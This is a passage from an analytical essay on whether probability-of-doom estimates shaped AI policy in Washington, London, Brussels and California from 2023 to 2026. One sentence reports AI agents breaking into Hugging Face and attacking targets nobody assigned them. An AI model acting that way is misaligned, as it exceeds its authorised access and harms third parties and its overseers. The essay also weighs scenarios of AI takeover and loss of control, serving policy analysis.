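On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said, without giving a probability, that it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

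On 25 July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that AI could already help with some steps in making a biological weapon, and that extrapolation suggested a substantial risk of it filling in the missing steps within two to three years. This claim had more evidence behind it than a p(doom), because Anthropic had spent months testing its models with biosecurity specialists. At the same hearing, Stuart Russell described his field of research as the question of how people can keep power forever over machines that will become more powerful than they are (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

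In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for developers of advanced AI, which Altman had asked for in May. The hearings may have changed how both senators saw the subject, which would be conceptual use of the warnings they heard. But those warnings did not include a probability of extinction, so the senators were not using an estimate.

### Britain before the Bletchley summit

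In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an AI adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, told TalkTV that the models he expected in two years' time could pose threats that would "kill many humans, not all humans". When the interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not zero". Headlines presented the first answer as a warning that AI could kill many people within two years, but Clifford had only said when he expected the models to arrive and had not predicted when anyone would die. He objected on Twitter, saying that the risks were real but that views varied widely and the subject was nuanced.

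The remark had no visible effect on policy. The government had already announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. Sunak announced an international AI safety summit two days after the interview, but governments take longer than two days to plan a summit.

In October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper and two supporting papers on the risks of the most advanced AI. Officials at the Government Office for Science wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and that many experts considered it very unlikely. They described five scenarios for 2030 instead of giving a percentage. The scenarios ranged from one in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable systems behave unpredictably. Officials can use scenarios to discuss what they would do without first agreeing on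 how likely each one is, but a minister with a limited budget cannot tell which to prepare for.

Sunak used a similar approach in a speech on 26 October. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction statement, which contained no number. He added that people need not lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be serious enough for leaders to act anyway. That argument works for almost any probability above zero, so a sceptic could not defeat it with a lower estimate, but it also does not show how much action is enough. Sunak said it was too early to write laws and announced an institute to test AI models. This looks like conceptual use of the experts' warning, since extinction had become a reason for the state to examine AI models itself.

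A House of Lords committee came closer to an estimate in February 2024, when it concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly likely not to within ten. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80–90%. If the committee used the phrase that way, its conclusion implied a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade, as high as Hinton's estimate. The committee presumably meant a much lower chance, because it wanted the government to pay more attention to immediate risks and to AI's benefits.

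### A closed forum on doomsday

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" by asking everyone taking part for their p(doom), according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, some people declined to give one, and a participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". Schumer later refused to tell reporters his own figure. The question was not in his prepared speech, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), in which he promised to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms".

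Participants also submitted written statements of up to five pages. The most worried participants gave no percentages. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, called human extinction the "most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's goals. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He also admitted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory.

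Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, estimated the risk of an AI takeover in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He split the takeover into three steps and guessed an upper limit for the probability of each. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than one in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it at less than one in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at less than one in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of less than one in 10 million over the next hundred years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

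Rasmussen's team used the same method for reactors, and Ng's version has the same weakness, because his steps may share a cause. An AI system able to outwit every other system watching it would probably also be better at getting hold of a weapon. If this superiority caused both failures every time, the chance of both would be one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and the result would rise to one in 100,000 with the same three inputs. Ng also calculated the risk from only one route to extinction, whereas the reactor team added up every route they could find. But he gave each input as an upper limit, so not all his errors make the result too low.

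Bourgon's claim applies only if someone builds smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, while Ng's covers the next century whatever happens. The two claims still conflict. If building such AI before solving alignment makes extinction more likely than not, Ng's estimate can be right only if the chance of anyone doing so in that period is less than about one in five million. Bourgon and Ng disagreed either about whether anyone will build such systems or about what the systems would do, and the senators could not have learned which from a list of p(doom) figures.

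Ng wanted more estimates from better sources, so he asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy and require them to write out realistic risk scenarios and quantify the chance of each. Bengio and Stuart Russell wanted a rule that did not require a probability estimate. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell called claims that human-level AI is near "hard to evaluate" and argued that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

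With that approach, a regulator would not have to choose between Bourgon's estimate and Ng's. The regulator would still have to decide how safe is safe enough, and in nuclear power part of the answer was a probability. Russell avoided some of this difficulty by proposing red lines. A system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to be taken off the market, and an inspector can observe whether a system has done either. He conceded that a system could do harm without crossing any red line.

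Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with higher energies for billions of years without harm. There is no such record for superhuman AI, which weakens the comparison. But Omaar also wrote that policymakers cannot know which experts are right about the future, and proposed an institute to define human-level AI, test for it and raise the alarm if anyone built it. She reported critics' concern that an AI version of the UN's climate panel might produce only a brittle consensus, because there is so little research to summarise. Janet Haven of Data & Society told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks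 was to deal with the harm AI was already doing (Data & Society, 2023).

Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that Todd Young, a Republican co-host, concluded that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level" and wanted a method for measuring them. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer concluded that Congress must create guardrails and that the federal government should help speed up alignment research.

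In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, Young and two colleagues, published a roadmap based on nine forums with more than 150 experts. Its most prominent number was a target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, taken from an earlier national commission. On risk, the group asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, and to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). The group had asked the experts for a probability the previous December, received conflicting answers, and passed the question to the committees. This was conceptual use of the estimates at most, and it led to a request for better measurement, as with the bills on AI and jobs.

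In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. This is close to what Ng had wanted, although he opposed regulating AI models themselves.

### Lina Khan's 15% and the Gladstone report

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was one of the few senior officials to give a number. In November 2023 the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, asked for her p(doom), and she said she had to stay an optimist and put it at perhaps 15%. Since she presented a 15% chance of disaster as optimistic, she was probably expressing a mood. Her figure had no use in policy, because the FTC's AI inquiries at the time concerned consumer protection and competition, and the grounds for them did not depend on her estimate. Even so, in a report for the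 State Department, a small company called Gladstone AI listed her among the prominent people who had warned of existential risk.

The State Department's nonproliferation bureau sought the report in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. The contract was worth $250,000, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people over more than a year and delivered the 247-page report in February 2024. The report recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed, and consider jail terms for publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

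Gladstone privately asked experts at the leading AI companies how likely an AI incident was to have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, CNN).

These estimates are more extreme than they first appear because they cover only one year. If the risk stayed constant, 4% a year would become 34% over ten years, and 20% a year would become 89%. Even the lowest answer is about four times the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. But the outcome being estimated was much vaguer than extinction. One employee told Gladstone that releasing a certain model openly could "break democracy", and some people would call that global and irreversible.

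The deadline for these estimates has also passed, which is rare for estimates of this kind. There was no obvious incident on that scale in 2024. That is only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, because someone who had said 20% still gave a quiet year an 80% chance, while someone who had said almost zero gave it nearly 100%.

Reporters mostly led with the phrase "extinction-level threat", which Gladstone had used for the worst case, and mentioned the poll later or not at all. Time and CNN both explained that an outside contractor had written the report for the government. TweakTown did too in its first sentence, but later called it "The US State Department report", which made a contractor's opinion sound official. The report's first page carried a disclaimer that its recommendations did not reflect the views of the department or the government, and an official repeated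 this to CNN. When CNN asked the White House about the report, a spokesperson praised President Biden's existing executive order on AI. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) quoted the data scientist David Bader, who saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats.

Gladstone had a stake in the report's conclusions. It was a four-person company that sold AI briefings to government employees, and the report recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, who wrote the report with two others, left Gladstone to start a political fund for AI safety legislation, which launched the day the report came out.

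The bureau had designed the contract for instrumental use, because it needed the findings to make a specific decision. It did not answer when Time asked what it had decided. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had said Congress was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock", and Congress did not adopt it. Nobody has linked any federal action to the 4–20% poll, so on the available evidence governments did not use it.

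### California asks for evidence

California's legislature went further than Congress in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill did not include a probability of disaster. Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard to many kinds of danger, and a judge or jury would have decided later how much caution was enough.

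The experts who had publicly disagreed about p(doom) also disagreed about the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, while Ng and LeCun opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, objected that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as disinformation and discrimination. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also asked an audience which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he couldn't solve for everything.

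Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message argued that a rule based on a model's size could give people a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to a law not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention anyone's p(doom), and a different estimate would not have met either objection. Some of the largest AI companies were lobbying against the bill, so the lack of evidence may not have been his only reason for the veto.

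California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended policies that would produce evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. That September he signed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which includes both requirements, protects employees who report dangers, and cites the group's work. Of these episodes, this is the clearest case of expert advice being used directly in making policy, and the advice did not depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

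### AI 2027 and the vice-president

The most widely read forecast of 2025 was AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI taking over its own development. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April. In the story, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

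Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues used two methods to estimate when a superhuman AI programmer would arrive. The first used the time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They projected its growth forward to the length they thought a superhuman programmer would need. In the second, they estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each way real work is harder. Both methods combined data with the forecasters' own guesses and gave a wide range of dates. The year 2027 was among the most likely, but Kokotajlo's median when the story came out was 2028 and Lifland's was later.

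In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections concerned the assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

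Under this assumption, AI will be able to handle tasks of any length in under four years, whatever it can do today. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or about 24 months. Starting from 36-second tasks, a hundredth as long, would take about 35 months. With a constant doubling time, the same progress would take 33 and 63 months. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumption, and less on the data than readers might have thought. titotal also found mistakes in the code and showed that several different curves fit the few data points about equally well.

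Kokotajlo's team accepted some of the corrections and changed the model. They still defended the idea of acceleration, arguing that AI will speed up AI research. That is a reasonable argument for faster growth, but it does not show that the speed-up is 10% per doubling.

AI 2027 had reached the White House by May 2025, when Vice-President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A race with China also drives the plot of AI 2027, so the paper may have changed Vance's view or matched one he already held. Three months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win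 the AI future. One remark in an interview is weak evidence even of conceptual use, in which research changes how policymakers think about an issue, and no federal policy in 2025 depended on the date in the paper's title.

In late 2025 Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the story, and his team released a new model with later dates. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The article compared the new forecast for fully automated programming, the early 2030s, with the story's date of 2027. This made the change look bigger than it was, because Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 when the story came out. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the dates earlier in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would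 rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones went from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is about where he had started, though he had since redefined the milestone.

### What official texts used instead of a probability

Most official texts from these years relied on thresholds. These were usually set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company knows that number before the model exists and an official can check it.

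| Text | Threshold | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | more than 10²⁶ operations | the company reports its safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | more than 10²⁵ operations | the company must assess and reduce "systemic risk" |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
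| California SB 53 (2025) | more than 10²⁶ operations | the company publishes its safety practices and reports incidents |

Officials set these thresholds without using anyone's risk estimate. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was somewhat more than any company was thought to have used by 2023, so it separated future models from existing ones. Ng had told senators that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, just as an electric motor's horsepower is a poor guide to whether someone will put it in a blender or a weapon. Bengio accepted computing power as a temporary proxy because regulators have to decide before they know what a new model can do. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, which shows that these technical-looking numbers depend heavily on judgement.

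(What moved the politicians behind these texts is harder to trace. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI at Camp David and come away with more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025.)

Capability thresholds are more directly tied to the danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless they reduced them. A model could reach that level by being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, for example. Laboratories can test for that ability without agreeing on the odds of extinction. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies, from July 2025, does however require companies that sign it to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from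 their own models, in either numbers or words.

The governments that met at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI capabilities can advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late for some measures to work.

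Bengio and more than 100 other experts kept the dilemma in the second edition, published in February 2026. They set out several paths that AI progress could take by 2030, from a stall to rapid acceleration, and reported that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, without averaging the disagreement into a single figure. This reflected the evidence accurately and kept a median from becoming the headline, as it had with AI Impacts' surveys. But officials still have to decide whether acting too early or too late would be the worse mistake, and that depends partly on how likely the disaster is.

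## 2024 to 2026: should such probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, argued that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They accept that people can give sensible probabilities for events that have never happened, and think forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending could help officials. But they argue that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom, and that an estimate such as 10% isn't a reason unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

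### Three ways to defend a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these works for the risk of extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the questions that account for most of the uncertainty.

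They are right about a takeover as a whole, but some of the steps towards it are less unusual. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there has been a small record of AI systems attacking targets that nobody told them to attack. This record should raise anyone's estimate of the probability of that step, but it doesn't show that a future system could hold out against every attempt to stop it.

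Theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They have also used data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on loss of control.

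*AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, comes closer to a theory by sorting the ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If such AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity would go extinct only if all four failed. If each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. It would be 0.16% if each chance were 20%, and 41% if each were 80%. The list makes it easier to see where people disagree, but someone still has to guess the four probabilities, as Andrew Ng had to guess his three in 2023.

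Another approach is to forecast disasters of several sizes, some of them small enough to observe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems predict AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses. This resembles the asteroid method, but the same physics applies to asteroids of every size, whereas a billion pounds lost to AI-assisted fraud and a takeover by an AI system would have very different causes. A good record of predicting fraud would therefore be little evidence that forecasts of takeovers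 are accurate.

### Can a good record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate of AI risk, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize exaggerating rare risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but reports any probability below 1% as 1%, even one in a million. The forecasters answer separate sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration.

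That goes too far, because only one question in a hundred in their example is about an event with a true probability below 1%. A tester who asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster rates 300 unrelated events at 1% each. If the forecaster is right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true risks are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and the tester will have good reason to doubt the forecaster. The test becomes impractical for smaller probabilities, since a tester would need 30,000 questions to have equal reason to doubt someone who says one in 10,000.

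However, the 300 questions would have to be about things like bank failures and earthquakes, and someone can be right about those and wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The problem with track records is therefore mostly the lack of a reference class again, and more testing of forecasters would help only if the test questions resembled the question about AI risk.

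Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they think forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Their argument about incentives is weaker. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of a range. But a forecaster who considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be the true risk should report the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure without any exaggeration.

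In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and, as they also claim, likely to increase it. They had written in a note to the essay that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of evidence. But Stuart Russell had put that burden on developers in his 2023 statement to senators. The two sides disagree about who is imposing on whom, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle that.

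In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote in a new introduction that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They said they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and noted that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They mainly hoped policymakers would recognise that a p(doom), unlike almost every other forecast they see, doesn't come from a validated method.

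A well-founded estimate may not be enough to make governments act either. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those improvements. Pandemics have a long history to draw on, so the lack of a reference class can't explain the neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward spending on relief rather than on preparation.

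### What people gain from stating a number

Defenders of p(doom) reply that people act on probabilities whether or not they state them. Suppose a minister refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. The minister is acting as though the chance of the disaster is below one in a thousand. If the minister says so openly, other people can check whether the government treats floods and epidemics the same way. This argument gives officials a good reason to work out what probabilities their decisions imply, but little reason to believe an expert's number. The minister may also have refused because the budget was tight, without having any view about the risk.

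Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal disagreements. Two experts may both call a risk "significant" when one means 1% and the other 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from Lina Khan, who gave her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, and they conclude that people interpret the same number very differently. That is true, but if Khan had only said she was an optimist, nobody would have known how far her view was from theirs.

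Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters mostly express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret as vague fears. They would prefer a statement as blunt as the 2023 one on extinction, though they reject its claim. But many decisions don't require a precise number, because it can be enough to know whether the risk is above or below a certain level.

### When a tenfold disagreement changes the choice

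Call the probability of a disaster p and the loss it would cause L. A measure costs C and removes a share e of the risk. It is worth its cost if p × e × L is greater than C, so the probability has to exceed a threshold of

p* = C / (e × L).

Suppose a hypothetical disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. One expert puts its probability over the next ten years at 1%, and another at 10%. The costs and effects in the table are also invented.

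| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests and incident reports | $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| A long pause in training the largest models | $2 trillion | 50% | 4% | no | yes |
| A ban on most advanced AI | $16 trillion | 80% | 20% | no | no |

The experts' tenfold disagreement affects only the decision about the pause, because only the pause has a threshold between their estimates. They can agree to pay for the tests and reject the ban without agreeing on p. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. In this example, the tests would be worth $1 billion at 1% but not at 0.01%.

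The share of the risk that a policy removes, e, is also a guess. If the tests remove only 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, their threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the expert who said 1% becomes indifferent. A disagreement about how well the tests work can therefore matter as much as a tenfold disagreement about p(doom). If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, e is negative for the pause and the ban, and neither is worth it at any probability. They disagree with supporters of a pause about its effects as well as about how likely disaster is.

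The estimate of p also hardly matters if the loss L is large enough. Some people count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, which makes L so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Any measure that helps at all is then justified, whether p is 10% or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the stakes are infinite.

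### Objections from people who think the risk is high

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, but he dislikes p(doom) too. In 2008 he advised people, in most cases, not to give numerical probabilities for conclusions they reached without numbers. He has since complained about people trading p(doom) figures, and would rather ask them what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

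The answers would probably be more informative. Someone who answers "nothing" expects a different future from someone who wants a worldwide ban, and both have to say something about how they think AI will develop. But his question is harder to answer, because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and several measures might be enough together when none is enough alone. No realistic policy would reduce the risk to zero either, so people would have to decide whether a remaining risk of 1% or 10% counts as preventing extinction, and they would again have to estimate probabilities.

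Other people who worry about AI complain that "doom" covers several outcomes, so someone with a p(doom) of 45% might put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% but the chance of extinction at only 20%.

A p(doom) also combines the chance that people will build a dangerous system with the chance that the system will cause a disaster. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century and, if so, an 11% chance that it would kill everyone. Ben puts the same two chances at 11% and 90%. Both have a p(doom) of about 10%, but Anna has more reason to support research that makes superintelligence safer, and Ben has more reason to make sure nobody builds it.

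Someone's p(doom) also depends on what they expect governments to do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this matters using the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a space agency to deflect it, the probability of disaster is low, but a government that cancelled the mission because of that low probability would cause the disaster. Asteroid analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the risk as if nobody will intervene. It is unclear what that would mean for AI, because AI depends on human activity to exist at all, and companies make their systems more controllable partly to make them better products.

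Someone may therefore give a low p(doom) because they expect strict regulation, so quoting it as evidence that regulation is unnecessary would be a mistake. To decide on a particular measure, a minister needs two estimates from the same person, one with the measure and one without. The difference between them is p × e in the threshold formula. Both estimates would still be guesses, but they would at least be relevant to the decision.

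Harford doubts the usefulness of p(doom) for a related reason. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from the mainframes they sold or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped them.

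### Belief, plausibility and a half-hidden die

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that officials ask experts for more than a single probability. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the idea with a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three.

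Each side of the die has a one-in-six chance of coming up. If the three hidden sides are all blank, the die has one star, and the chance of rolling a star is 1/6. If all three have stars, the die has four, and the chance is 4/6. The true chance must therefore be between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure the belief in a star, meaning how far the evidence supports it. The upper figure is the plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against a star (1 − 2/6). The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance.

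To give a single probability, the player has to assume something about the hidden sides. If they have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, the chance is 1/3, which is Lohn's answer. If each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the chance is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or about 42%.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A confident adviser might answer 10% and 90%, which leaves nothing unknown. A less certain adviser might answer 1% and 9%, which leaves 90% unknown. If the unknown part is divided in the same proportion as the known part, both advisers have a p(doom) of 10%. But the confident adviser's belief (the evidence for disaster) and plausibility (belief plus the unknown part) are both 10%, while the uncertain adviser's are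 1% and 91%. A minister who hears only "10%" from each would miss this difference. More research could change the uncertain adviser's mind but would be of little use to the confident one.

Lohn also uses the method to look for the source of a disagreement. His example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, in which the two groups' first estimates differed 250-fold. He shows that both groups could in theory have had the same belief in catastrophe:

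| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In that case they would have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim they thought this. Nobody asked them his two questions, and their arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

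The table also shows a weakness in the method. When experts know very little, the rule for dividing the unknown part can affect their probability more than the evidence does. Lohn divides it in proportion to the evidence. Dividing it equally, as the player might do with the hidden sides of the die, would turn 0.1% and 25% into about 25% and 50%. The two groups' estimates would then differ by a factor of two instead of 250, although neither group had learned anything.

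Belief and plausibility can also leave a minister without an answer. With the uncertain adviser's range of 1% to 91%, the safety tests in the earlier example are still worth paying for, because their threshold of 0.1% is below the whole range. But the thresholds for the pause (4%) and the ban (20%) fall inside it. A minister who won't act without positive evidence would reject both measures, while one who guards against any risk that hasn't been ruled out would adopt at least one of them. The range makes it clear that the evidence doesn't settle which minister is right, whereas a single figure of 10% would have hidden this.

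Combining several experts' answers is harder still. In Lohn's example, two independent experts put the evidence for catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both say the rest is unknown, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both say the rest is evidence against catastrophe, a standard rule discards the cases where they contradict each other and gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%. Another rule treats those contradictions as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. When experts conflict like this, belief and plausibility can't always serve as lower and upper bounds on a probability, as they do for the die.

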